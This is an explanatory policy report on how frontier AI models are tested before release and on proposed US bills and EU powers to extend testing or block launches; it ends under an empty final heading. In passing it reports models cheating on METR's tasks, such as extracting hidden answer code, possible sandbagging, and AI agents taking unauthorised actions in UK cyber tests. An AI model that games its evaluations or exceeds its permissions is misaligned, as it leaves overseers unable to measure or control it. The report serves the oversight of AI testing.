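# Independent authorities that can extend AI testing and override its budget and schedule

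## How the scope, time and cost of AI testing are set today

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them as systems no more than a year behind the best that exist. The companies that develop these models test them before release, and since at least 2023 some have also let outsiders test them, including nonprofit research groups, commercial firms and a few government institutes. These outside testers look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as hacking or building a biological weapon, and for behaviour that nobody asked for, such as lying. The developer mostly decides how far their testing may go. During 2026 legislators and researchers have proposed several schemes that would give some of that control to an outside body.

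### Evaluation, audit and verification

In an evaluation, testers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the model proves very good at hacking, the developer may train it to refuse certain requests from the general public. If it lies, the developer may disclose this or postpone the release. The developer may repeat the testing and fixing several times before deciding on release. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to conclude much from the results beyond the particular settings of the test. So there is no agreed point at which a model has had enough testing.

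An audit covers the company as well as the model. As Brundage and colleagues define it, a third party with deep access to non-public information rigorously checks a developer's safety and security claims and assesses its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an auditor would examine information security, how the company uses models internally and how managers reach safety decisions, none of which an evaluator can see by only sending questions to a model.

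Verification is narrower. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe it as establishing whether an AI tool meets specified requirements within a defined boundary: this version, for these uses, under these conditions. A new version needs a new look. (The organisations in their title are private bodies that a government would license to do the work.)

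People use the three words loosely, and CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) groups them all under third-party assessment. The differences still matter to the people who do the work. METR, a US nonprofit, wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not meant to claim to have audited anything. Some of its later work is closer to an audit. In May 2026 it reviewed a section of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, examining the company's written argument about automated research (METR, 2026).

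### Five decisions

For any AI test, someone has to decide five things. The first is scope, meaning the questions, model versions, uses and methods the test covers. The second is access, meaning what the evaluator may see and use. The third is how many days the evaluator has between receiving the model and reporting. The fourth is the budget for salaries, computing and use of the model itself. The fifth is what happens to the launch if the result is bad or the testing is unfinished by the launch date.

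Different parties can set the scope, time and cost of a test. An evaluator may be completely free to choose its methods but have only three days to use them. Kalkar and colleagues find, though, that in practice frontier companies largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays and what the public learns. Brundage and colleagues add that access to non-public information usually comes through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see.

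Two government bodies take part in testing on similar terms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, evaluates the safety and capabilities of advanced models. The administration recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but the older name is still more familiar. It has a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November. A bill to establish the center in law cleared a House committee in June. Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has roughly eight times the budget and tests models before release when developers let it.

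### One evaluation, from first access to published report

Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) in 2022, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* In November 2025, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, and published a dated account of how the work went.

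On 4 November, METR received an early checkpoint, a saved version of a model still in development. The next day it gained access to the model's reasoning traces, the working notes a model produces before it answers, and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model's training and its use inside the company. METR received a newer checkpoint on 7 November and answers to the most important questions on 10 November. It learned on 11 November that the newer checkpoint was the final one, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. METR collected the main results after that notice, and on 14 November it sent OpenAI a preliminary report to review. OpenAI published its safety document, the *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), on 18 November, and METR published its report the next day.

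METR says the work took two weeks. The preliminary report came ten days after first access and two days after the news of the bug.

The central test used 170 software tasks, each with an estimate of how long it takes a human. From the model's successes and failures, METR calculated its "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. This was 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for the earlier GPT-5, with a margin of error from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. The estimate depended partly on judgement. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, staff confirmed 14 by hand, and METR scored those as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to about 3 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected the trend six months ahead, to a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. It concluded that OpenAI's models would pose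 little risk of speeding up AI research more than tenfold or surviving on their own outside human control, the two risks it was studying.

Of the five decisions, METR made the one about scope, but its access limited what it could choose. It left out alignment (whether the model pursues the goals its developers intend), misuse, chemical and biological weapons, and persuasion. It also left out whether the model might sabotage work inside the lab, which it had covered for GPT-5. METR wrote that a convincing answer to that question might need much deeper collaboration with the developer.

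OpenAI decided what METR could access, and METR had to rely on several of OpenAI's assurances, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that training had not directly pressured the model to hide its reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified these assurances and assumed they were true. It also could not rule out that the model had deliberately underperformed, although it found no sign of this in the 81 transcripts it examined.

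OpenAI also controlled when METR received each version of the model, and therefore how much of the two weeks METR could use. METR was more independent financially. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its risk assessments, though developers give it model access and tokens, the units they use to measure model use.

METR described no condition under which a bad finding would have delayed the release. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood the review to be about confidential information and says it changed no conclusion because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public material, so METR told readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

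### How many days evaluators get

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may sign, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for testing most systemic risks and for most evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, states that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, compares both with the testing periods that developers and evaluators have made public. Its 2025 and 2026 entries with a definite length are listed below.

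| Model | Release | Outside evaluator | Disclosed window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | a week or less |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
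| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | CAISI | one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | 8 days |

Only GPT-5 comes close to the yardstick of 20 business days. METR had a first version four weeks before launch and worked on it for three weeks. The list needs some care because its compiler had an AI model do the research and spot-checked the result. Many developers also disclose no duration, so the sample may not be typical, and the days of access are not always days of testing. A small update may need less than 20 business days, and METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be an incremental improvement.

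Opus 4.6 is harder to excuse on those grounds, because an evaluator said the time was too short. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions, received a first checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and a second on 26 January. It expected the experiments it wanted to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give any formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February without one.

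Developers have said little in public about why the testing windows are so short. Anthropic acknowledged that outside testers of Sonnet 4.5 had worked on "fairly short notice", with a very rapid turnaround. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain that a longer evaluation ties up the employees who must supervise it and can interfere with the release schedule. They add that extra days let evaluators design tests for the particular model, repair the ones that break and run them again. Evaluators then miss fewer dangerous abilities and raise fewer false alarms, and having fewer false alarms benefits the developer.

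### What evaluators may see

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three grades. Black-box access lets the evaluator put questions to the model and read its output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers everything, including the activations (the numbers passing through the network as it runs) and the ability to train the model further. Outside evaluators often get only black-box access and little technical information. Companies limit access because someone with more of it could work out trade secrets, such as the model's size, or leak ways around its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues think that secure interfaces, temporary accounts and other precautions from older industries would address most of these risks, but they acknowledge that companies may lack the staff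 to implement them.

A developer's safeguards sometimes limit what evaluators can test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers that screened every prompt and either refused suspicious ones or sent them to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, several independent organisations said they could not fully evaluate the released model. Anthropic also kept prompts and outputs for 30 days, so some testers withheld their proprietary questions for fear of exposing them.

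Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access, the *Financial Times* reported. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's finding that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute. The institute had once had far more than black-box access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) notes that in 2025 its researchers received models at several stages of development, along with configurations and security information that Anthropic had not made public, and that their findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

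Anthropic has not explained why it did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1. A few weeks earlier, UK AISI had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during its cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had responded by pausing some external cyber evaluations, but it is not known whether these events affected the decision about Mythos 5.1. The episode shows that a government body with money and a record of useful findings could not obtain a model that the developer chose not to hand over.

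Even evaluators with generous access have usually been able to test only the model. Most third-party evaluations have not reached developers' live internal systems, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Since October 2026, Anthropic has let six METR employees work inside the company with access much like its own staff's, Reuters reported, though Anthropic chose the evaluator and wrote the terms.

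### Who is able to test independently

Shortages of money and skilled people limit AI testing before any developer does. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes control over a test's design, meaning what to measure and how to score it, from control over its infrastructure, which includes computing power, data, funding and access to the model. The study examined twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and the roles of ten national institutes in three joint testing exercises. In these cases, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure never achieved more than partial independence.

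In one of the exercises, a 2025 test of AI agents, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated and annotated data in Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing. No document shows Kenya running a model, though Adan and colleagues note that this does not prove it was unable to.

METR is much better off, but it also depends on developers for access. Of the eleven reports it published between September 2024 and November 2025, eight were done in partnership with the developer. The other three had no company involvement and covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights anyone can download. An outsider who wants to test a model before release needs the developer's permission if the model exists only on the developer's servers.

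### When the testing falls short

In June 2026, METR finished testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks without getting a time horizon measurement it considered robust (METR, 2026). It found more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, far outside the range the tasks can measure, when it counted as success. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours.

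METR still concluded that the model would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. That may well have been right, but harder tasks or a cheat-proof version of the old ones would have taken more time and money, and METR had no power to insist on either. According to the commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, only users the White House had approved could have the model at first. It is unclear what that approval required of the testing. In August the administration finalised a voluntary federal framework for testing models, but it had not published the framework by 10 September.

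An evaluator in this position can record its doubts, as METR did, or refuse to give an assessment, as Apollo did with Opus 4.6. Some developers change their models in response, but neither step extends the testing or delays a release. This leaves open who outside the company should be able to declare the agreed testing insufficient, and whether the developer must then pay for more testing and wait for it before release, or only hear the objection.

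## The case for a public authority that can hold back release

Some legislators and campaign groups want a government body to have the power to make a developer wait for more testing. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, made this case in a letter to US Senate leaders. They asked for a law requiring the government to set mandatory safety standards for advanced AI, and independent evaluators to examine models before a company deployed them, even for internal use. The signatories called the companies' recent promises of openness a step forward, but wrote that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

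### Why the power should belong to the state

Part of the case for a public authority is that a state can require access to models by law and fine companies that refuse. When Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving UK AISI access, the institute had no legal power to demand it. A state can also use secret information in its tests that it would not share with most private testers. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Clearances matter most for weapons, where a tester may need classified knowledge to recognise a dangerous answer. For other risks, the argument supports only a legal duty to provide access, since a law could also require developers to open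 their models to private evaluators.

Release dates are harder for an outsider to resist. Apollo had too little time to test Opus 4.6 and could only withhold its assessment. If the launch had needed a public body's consent, Anthropic would have had to wait or persuade that body that the missing tests did not matter. At present, when a developer is late with a checkpoint or an answer, the evaluator loses time. Under a release gate, a rule that a model may not be released until it meets a stated condition, the developer would lose time instead, so it would have a reason to provide checkpoints and answers early.

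Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, said at a House hearing that whether AI is American or Chinese, "it should not be released until we know it's safe" (Transformer, *Washington is waking up to AGI*). Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, also places the burden of proof on the companies, which she thinks "ought to be able to show they've done their homework".

Because there is no agreed point at which testing is enough, whoever stops the tests decides how much risk the public will bear. Supporters of a public authority want elected officials to answer for that decision. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in a statement with Maloy that "no industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*). Senator Adam Schiff, also a California Democrat,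 writes in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves, and that "unenforceable voluntary commitments" will not do for AI.

Voters seem to care about AI. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The question combined AI with data centres, so the result is weak evidence of support for any particular power over releases.

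Anthropic, a leading developer, accepts part of the case. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed independent safety testing and said the government should be able to block models that fail it, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### The SAFE AI Act

Jacobs, Maloy and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act in November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the bill with two others that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and they consider it the strongest of the three.

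The draft would take much of the control over scope away from the developer. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before both internal and external deployment, and the models would have to meet government safety standards. Internal deployment matters because a company can use a model for its own coding and research well before the public sees it. CAISI could also require a company to state and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

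Evaluators who already work at the developer's offices would also have more time. METR had two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, starting when OpenAI sent it a checkpoint. A resident government team could follow a model through development instead of fitting every test between a nearly finished version and the launch.

The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues mention no separate power to order more tests, and they do not say what would happen if the evaluators reported that they did not yet know whether a model was safe. Much of the bill's value as an override depends on who has the burden of proof. An unfinished test holds the model back if the developer must show that its model meets the standards, but it helps the developer if the Secretary must show that the model is dangerous.

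The Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the new Congress passed the bill in its first month, January 2027, routine testing would not begin until the middle of 2028. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.1 in less than a year. Until testing begins, the Secretary could stop models but would not have the resident evaluators who are supposed to supply the evidence for doing so.

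### The MONITOR Act

Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, promising "commonsense regulations" in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would create a full licensing regime, requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. They add that this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, as with GPT-5.6.

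Under a licensing rule, a developer needs approval before releasing a model, so an undecided authority can keep the model off the market without having to prove anything. This gives the authority an indirect way to extend testing. If a test report had gaps, it could refuse approval until someone filled them, and the developer would have to either pay for more work or not release the model.

Independent verification organisations (IVOs), the licensed private bodies that Kalkar and colleagues discuss, would test the models instead of the authority, as they would under the rival FRONTIER Act. Schiff wrote in September that he wanted "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. Whether IVOs would be independent depends heavily on who hires and pays them, which Hashim and colleagues do not mention. They also describe approval as tied to release, so the bill may do less than the SAFE AI Act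 about models that a company uses only internally.

### Earlier and rival proposals

Proposals for a federal authority over AI release predate this year's bills. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would have given the Department of Energy 90 days to start a testing programme for every model whose training used more than 10^26 operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data, model weights and design details on request. The department would run standardised tests, some of them classified, for dangers such as loss of control and "scheming behavior". The Energy Secretary could propose a new threshold, but only Congress could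 bring it into force.

Sources differ on what the bill required before release. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that a developer could not sell a model until it met the bill's safety criteria. ObjectSecurity, a security company, says the developer had to comply with the programme's obligations or face penalties of at least $1 million a day. Biometric Update also refers to compliance. On that reading, a developer could cooperate fully, get an alarming result and still release the model. This would fit the bill's purpose, which the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) states as giving Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later oversight. According to the text on congress.wiki, the department would then have to draw up a plan for permanent supervision, with recommendations on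 standards and licensing. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a safety bill of Hawley's was still among three AI bills with no date for a vote.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November 2026 with the New York Republican Mike Lawler, would set a deadline for government testing of AI models. Developers would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, along with information about its training and safety tests, before its first release and again after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days to look for serious cyber capabilities and for help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could get 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer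 could release the model by default, so the agency could extend its testing only once.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go further with a framework modeled on the supervision of national banks, which she has not yet introduced as a bill. AI companies would need a public charter, renewed every ten years. Before releasing a high-risk system, a company would have to demonstrate the system's safety in an isolated government testing facility and win federal approval. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that charter fees would fund the authority in charge.

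A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, would make companies suspend advanced AI development without waiting for a particular model. The suspension would last until a new federal department had set safety requirements. The bill would also ban superintelligence permanently (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

### The European Commission's powers under Article 92

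The European Union already has a public body with legal power to test models. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and heavier duties if their models carry "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Article 92 allows the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, to conduct its own evaluations of them.

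The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. It can then carry out an evaluation only if the company's documents are not enough to judge whether the company is complying with the law, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk to the Union, particularly after a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts, including members of that panel, to do the evaluation on its behalf.

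The Commission may demand access to a model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. Its request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline for giving access and the fines for refusal. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission wanted to examine a model as the UK institute wanted to examine Mythos 5.1, the developer could not refuse without risking this fine.

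Article 92 sets no limit on how long an evaluation may take, and the Commission decides what to look for. But the article does not require companies to delay a release, and the grounds for an evaluation will usually arise once a model is on the market. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission request that the company reduce the risk, restrict the model, or withdraw it. A company that ignores the request can face the same fines. The Commission has been able to fine these companies only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to show how firmly it will act.

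### More tests, delay and payment

The instruments differ most in what happens when the authority wants to go on testing and the developer wants to launch.

| Instrument | Can the authority get more tests? | Does release wait? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Probably, through its evaluators inside the company | Yes, for tests and standards | Unclear |
| MONITOR Act | In effect, by withholding approval | Yes, until approval | Unclear |
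| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Yes, within the Energy Department's programme | Yes, until the developer complies | Unclear |
| American AI Security Act | Once, for 30 days | Yes, for up to 60 days | Unclear |
| Jayapal's charter framework | Unclear | Yes, for high-risk systems | Companies, through charter fees |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Yes | No | No charge to the developer |

Cost is the least developed part of the American proposals. An authority that can legally order another month of tests still needs staff and computing power to run them. If its money comes from an annual appropriation, Congress sets the limit that the developer used to set. An earlier House draft, from June 2026, would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, as Axios reported in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). That is ten times its present budget, but the draft had CAISI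 writing voluntary standards and gave it no power to hold back release.

### Staffing, speed and political misuse

Critics doubt that a government agency could keep up with frontier releases. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, with a deadline after which developers could ship anyway. It concluded that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed, and that the agency would need enough staff and tools to evaluate every frontier release. Gottheimer's bill has the same weakness, because a developer could wait for the deadline to pass if the NSA were overstretched.

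The institute also replies that, because there are only about five frontier labs, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from scratch. Moving the work to private firms would not end the shortage of skilled people either, since METR also struggles to hire. The reply is convincing on the number of companies but less so on funding. CAISI could not put a capable team inside each of five labs on its present budget, and a bill that imposed the duty without funding it would produce the weak gate the institute describes.

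The second complaint is about delay. President Trump wrote in September that strong regulation would drive AI companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy", and the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress could not rush AI legislation (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Trump also regards the industry as critical to global competition and the stock market, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Schiff shares some of the worry and does not want to cede ground to China or protect today's leading companies from competitors.

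How much a pre-release review would slow the industry depends on its length. Thirty calendar days include about 21 working days. That is close to the EU code's benchmark and longer than any testing period that developers and evaluators disclosed for 2025 and early 2026. Amodei has floated a wait of 60 to 90 days before companies may use powerful new models to develop their successors, and Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A review of one or two months is therefore close to what one leading developer suggests for the whole industry. An open-ended review would be a much larger demand, and supporters of the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts have yet to explain what would stop a review from dragging on.

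Legislation is slow too. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of both chambers, and most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote. Any of these bills therefore needs a good number of Republican votes, or needs Trump to change his mind.

Political misuse is the objection to such an authority with the best recent example. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February 2026, and that in June Washington forced the company to suspend its most advanced models. The government used export controls, and Anthropic halted access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended (The News International's *What Anthropic's draft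 AI bill would let Washington block?*). CNA's report does not link the two events, and the suspension may have had good grounds. But a company in a dispute with the White House has reason to fear an official who can stop its products, and a rival on better terms might get its approvals sooner.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would leave the decision to a court. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt a model, and no other part of the government could suspend one. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

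Supporters of a stronger authority answer that the June suspension happened without any of their bills. The executive can already stop a model using export controls, which weren't designed for judging AI safety, whereas a statute could define the grounds and give the company a hearing. Jacobs's office promises "due process" and emergency powers only for serious and immediate danger. This is a good reply, but a Commerce Secretary who serves at the president's pleasure would still make the decision, and protecting the decision-maker from political removal would require separate rules.

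Relying on courts to stop a release is a particular problem for testing. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. A judge who needs evidence of imminent catastrophe could do little for evaluators who had run out of time, because the tests they didn't finish might have supplied that evidence.

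## The case for licensed private verifiers

A government agency with CAISI's budget could not gather enough evidence about every frontier release, so some legislators and researchers want private experts to do the testing under public control. The government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and revoke the licence of any that did poor work. The largest developers would have to hire an IVO. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, describes the aim as "a competitive marketplace of independent verifiers for frontier AI models".

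### Why private bodies might keep up with the science

AI tests go out of date quickly. METR's software tasks, for example, went from giving a usable measurement to an unreliable one in about seven months. A regulator that had written such a test into its rules would have needed a formal rule-making, with public notice and comment, to replace it, while a private body could start writing harder tasks the next day. Under a licensing system, the private body chooses the tests. The government approves its testing plan, including how it will keep its methods current, and withdraws the licence if those methods become obsolete.

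Competition among IVOs is supposed to help too, because they could try different methods and check each other's work. They could also pay salaries that a government agency would struggle to match, and their funding would not depend on an annual vote in Congress.

This argument works better against a government rulebook than against government testers. UK AISI is a public body, and its findings have already prompted changes at Anthropic. Private bodies would mainly add more teams, more money, and the pressure on each to keep its licence.

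Supporters also compare licensing with current arrangements. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. AP describes it as voluntary and largely focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful.

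*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author was AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, sorts audits into four assurance levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a system, and the highest is continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With such a scale, a law could specify how much assurance a developer must obtain instead of how long a test must last.

Americans seem to like the general idea. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 86% favoured mandatory independent safety standards for AI developers, even if development slowed, and a 2025 Fathom survey in which 67% had a positive impression of IVOs. But Fathom is campaigning for IVOs, and support for independent standards doesn't show whether people want private firms or government officials to apply them.

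### The FRONTIER Act and the draft before it

The main federal bill for private verification began as a deal over state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her.

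The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft published in June 2026, would have had CAISI license IVOs to audit developers twice a year. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Trahan's office, it would also have let CAISI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. That suggests the sponsors saw the government's hiring problem too. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

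Seven weeks later, on 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part about frontier models as a separate bill with four cosponsors (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). The Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act moved the licensing power from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It also limited the override of state law to transparency about risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. Purser praised its "strong auditing provisions" in a statement on Capitol Releases and asked for further improvements.

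The June draft included whistleblower protections. Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let members of the public report serious safety incidents confidentially, but an employee who knew that the company was hiding documents from its IVO might have no incident to report.

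Trahan released a summary of an updated bill on 19 November and promised the full text later, Targeted News Service reported. The July text would have barred states from imposing any new substantive obligations on developers in the three subjects. The main reported change is that the update would leave in place state laws that protect people more than the federal act and override weaker ones. Hashim and colleagues add that the revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July bill is therefore the fullest published account of the procedure, and some of its details may have changed.

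The July bill is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

### Who must hire an IVO, and who may become one

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models whose training used more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Only a "very large frontier developer" would have to hire an IVO, meaning a company that, with its affiliates, has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the past three years. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether it had followed its own published safety framework. An IVO would have to judge whether the framework and the company's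 practices were good enough.

The Under Secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them. A company that trained a dangerous model cheaply might therefore never need an IVO.

The bill treats safeguards as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Its definition of catastrophe uses the same thresholds of death, injury and damage as Anthropic's draft bill, but covers more causes, such as chemical weapons and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Supporters of a public authority want elected officials to answer for judgements like weighing benefits against deaths, but under this bill a private firm would make those judgements first. Kalkar and colleagues think IVOs should not decide which risks call for regulators to step in.

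To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe and check corrections, how it would keep pace with the technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary could grant the licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan proved misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan or lost its independence, or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception would give IVOs a reason to record their doubts, but it could also tempt them to protect themselves by listing every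 conceivable weakness, which would make the important ones harder to find.

The system would start slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO once the first IVO with room for a client was licensed. If the bill became law in January 2027, the Under Secretary took the full 180 days, and such an IVO was licensed immediately afterwards, developers would have until July 2028.

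### From the first request to an emergency order

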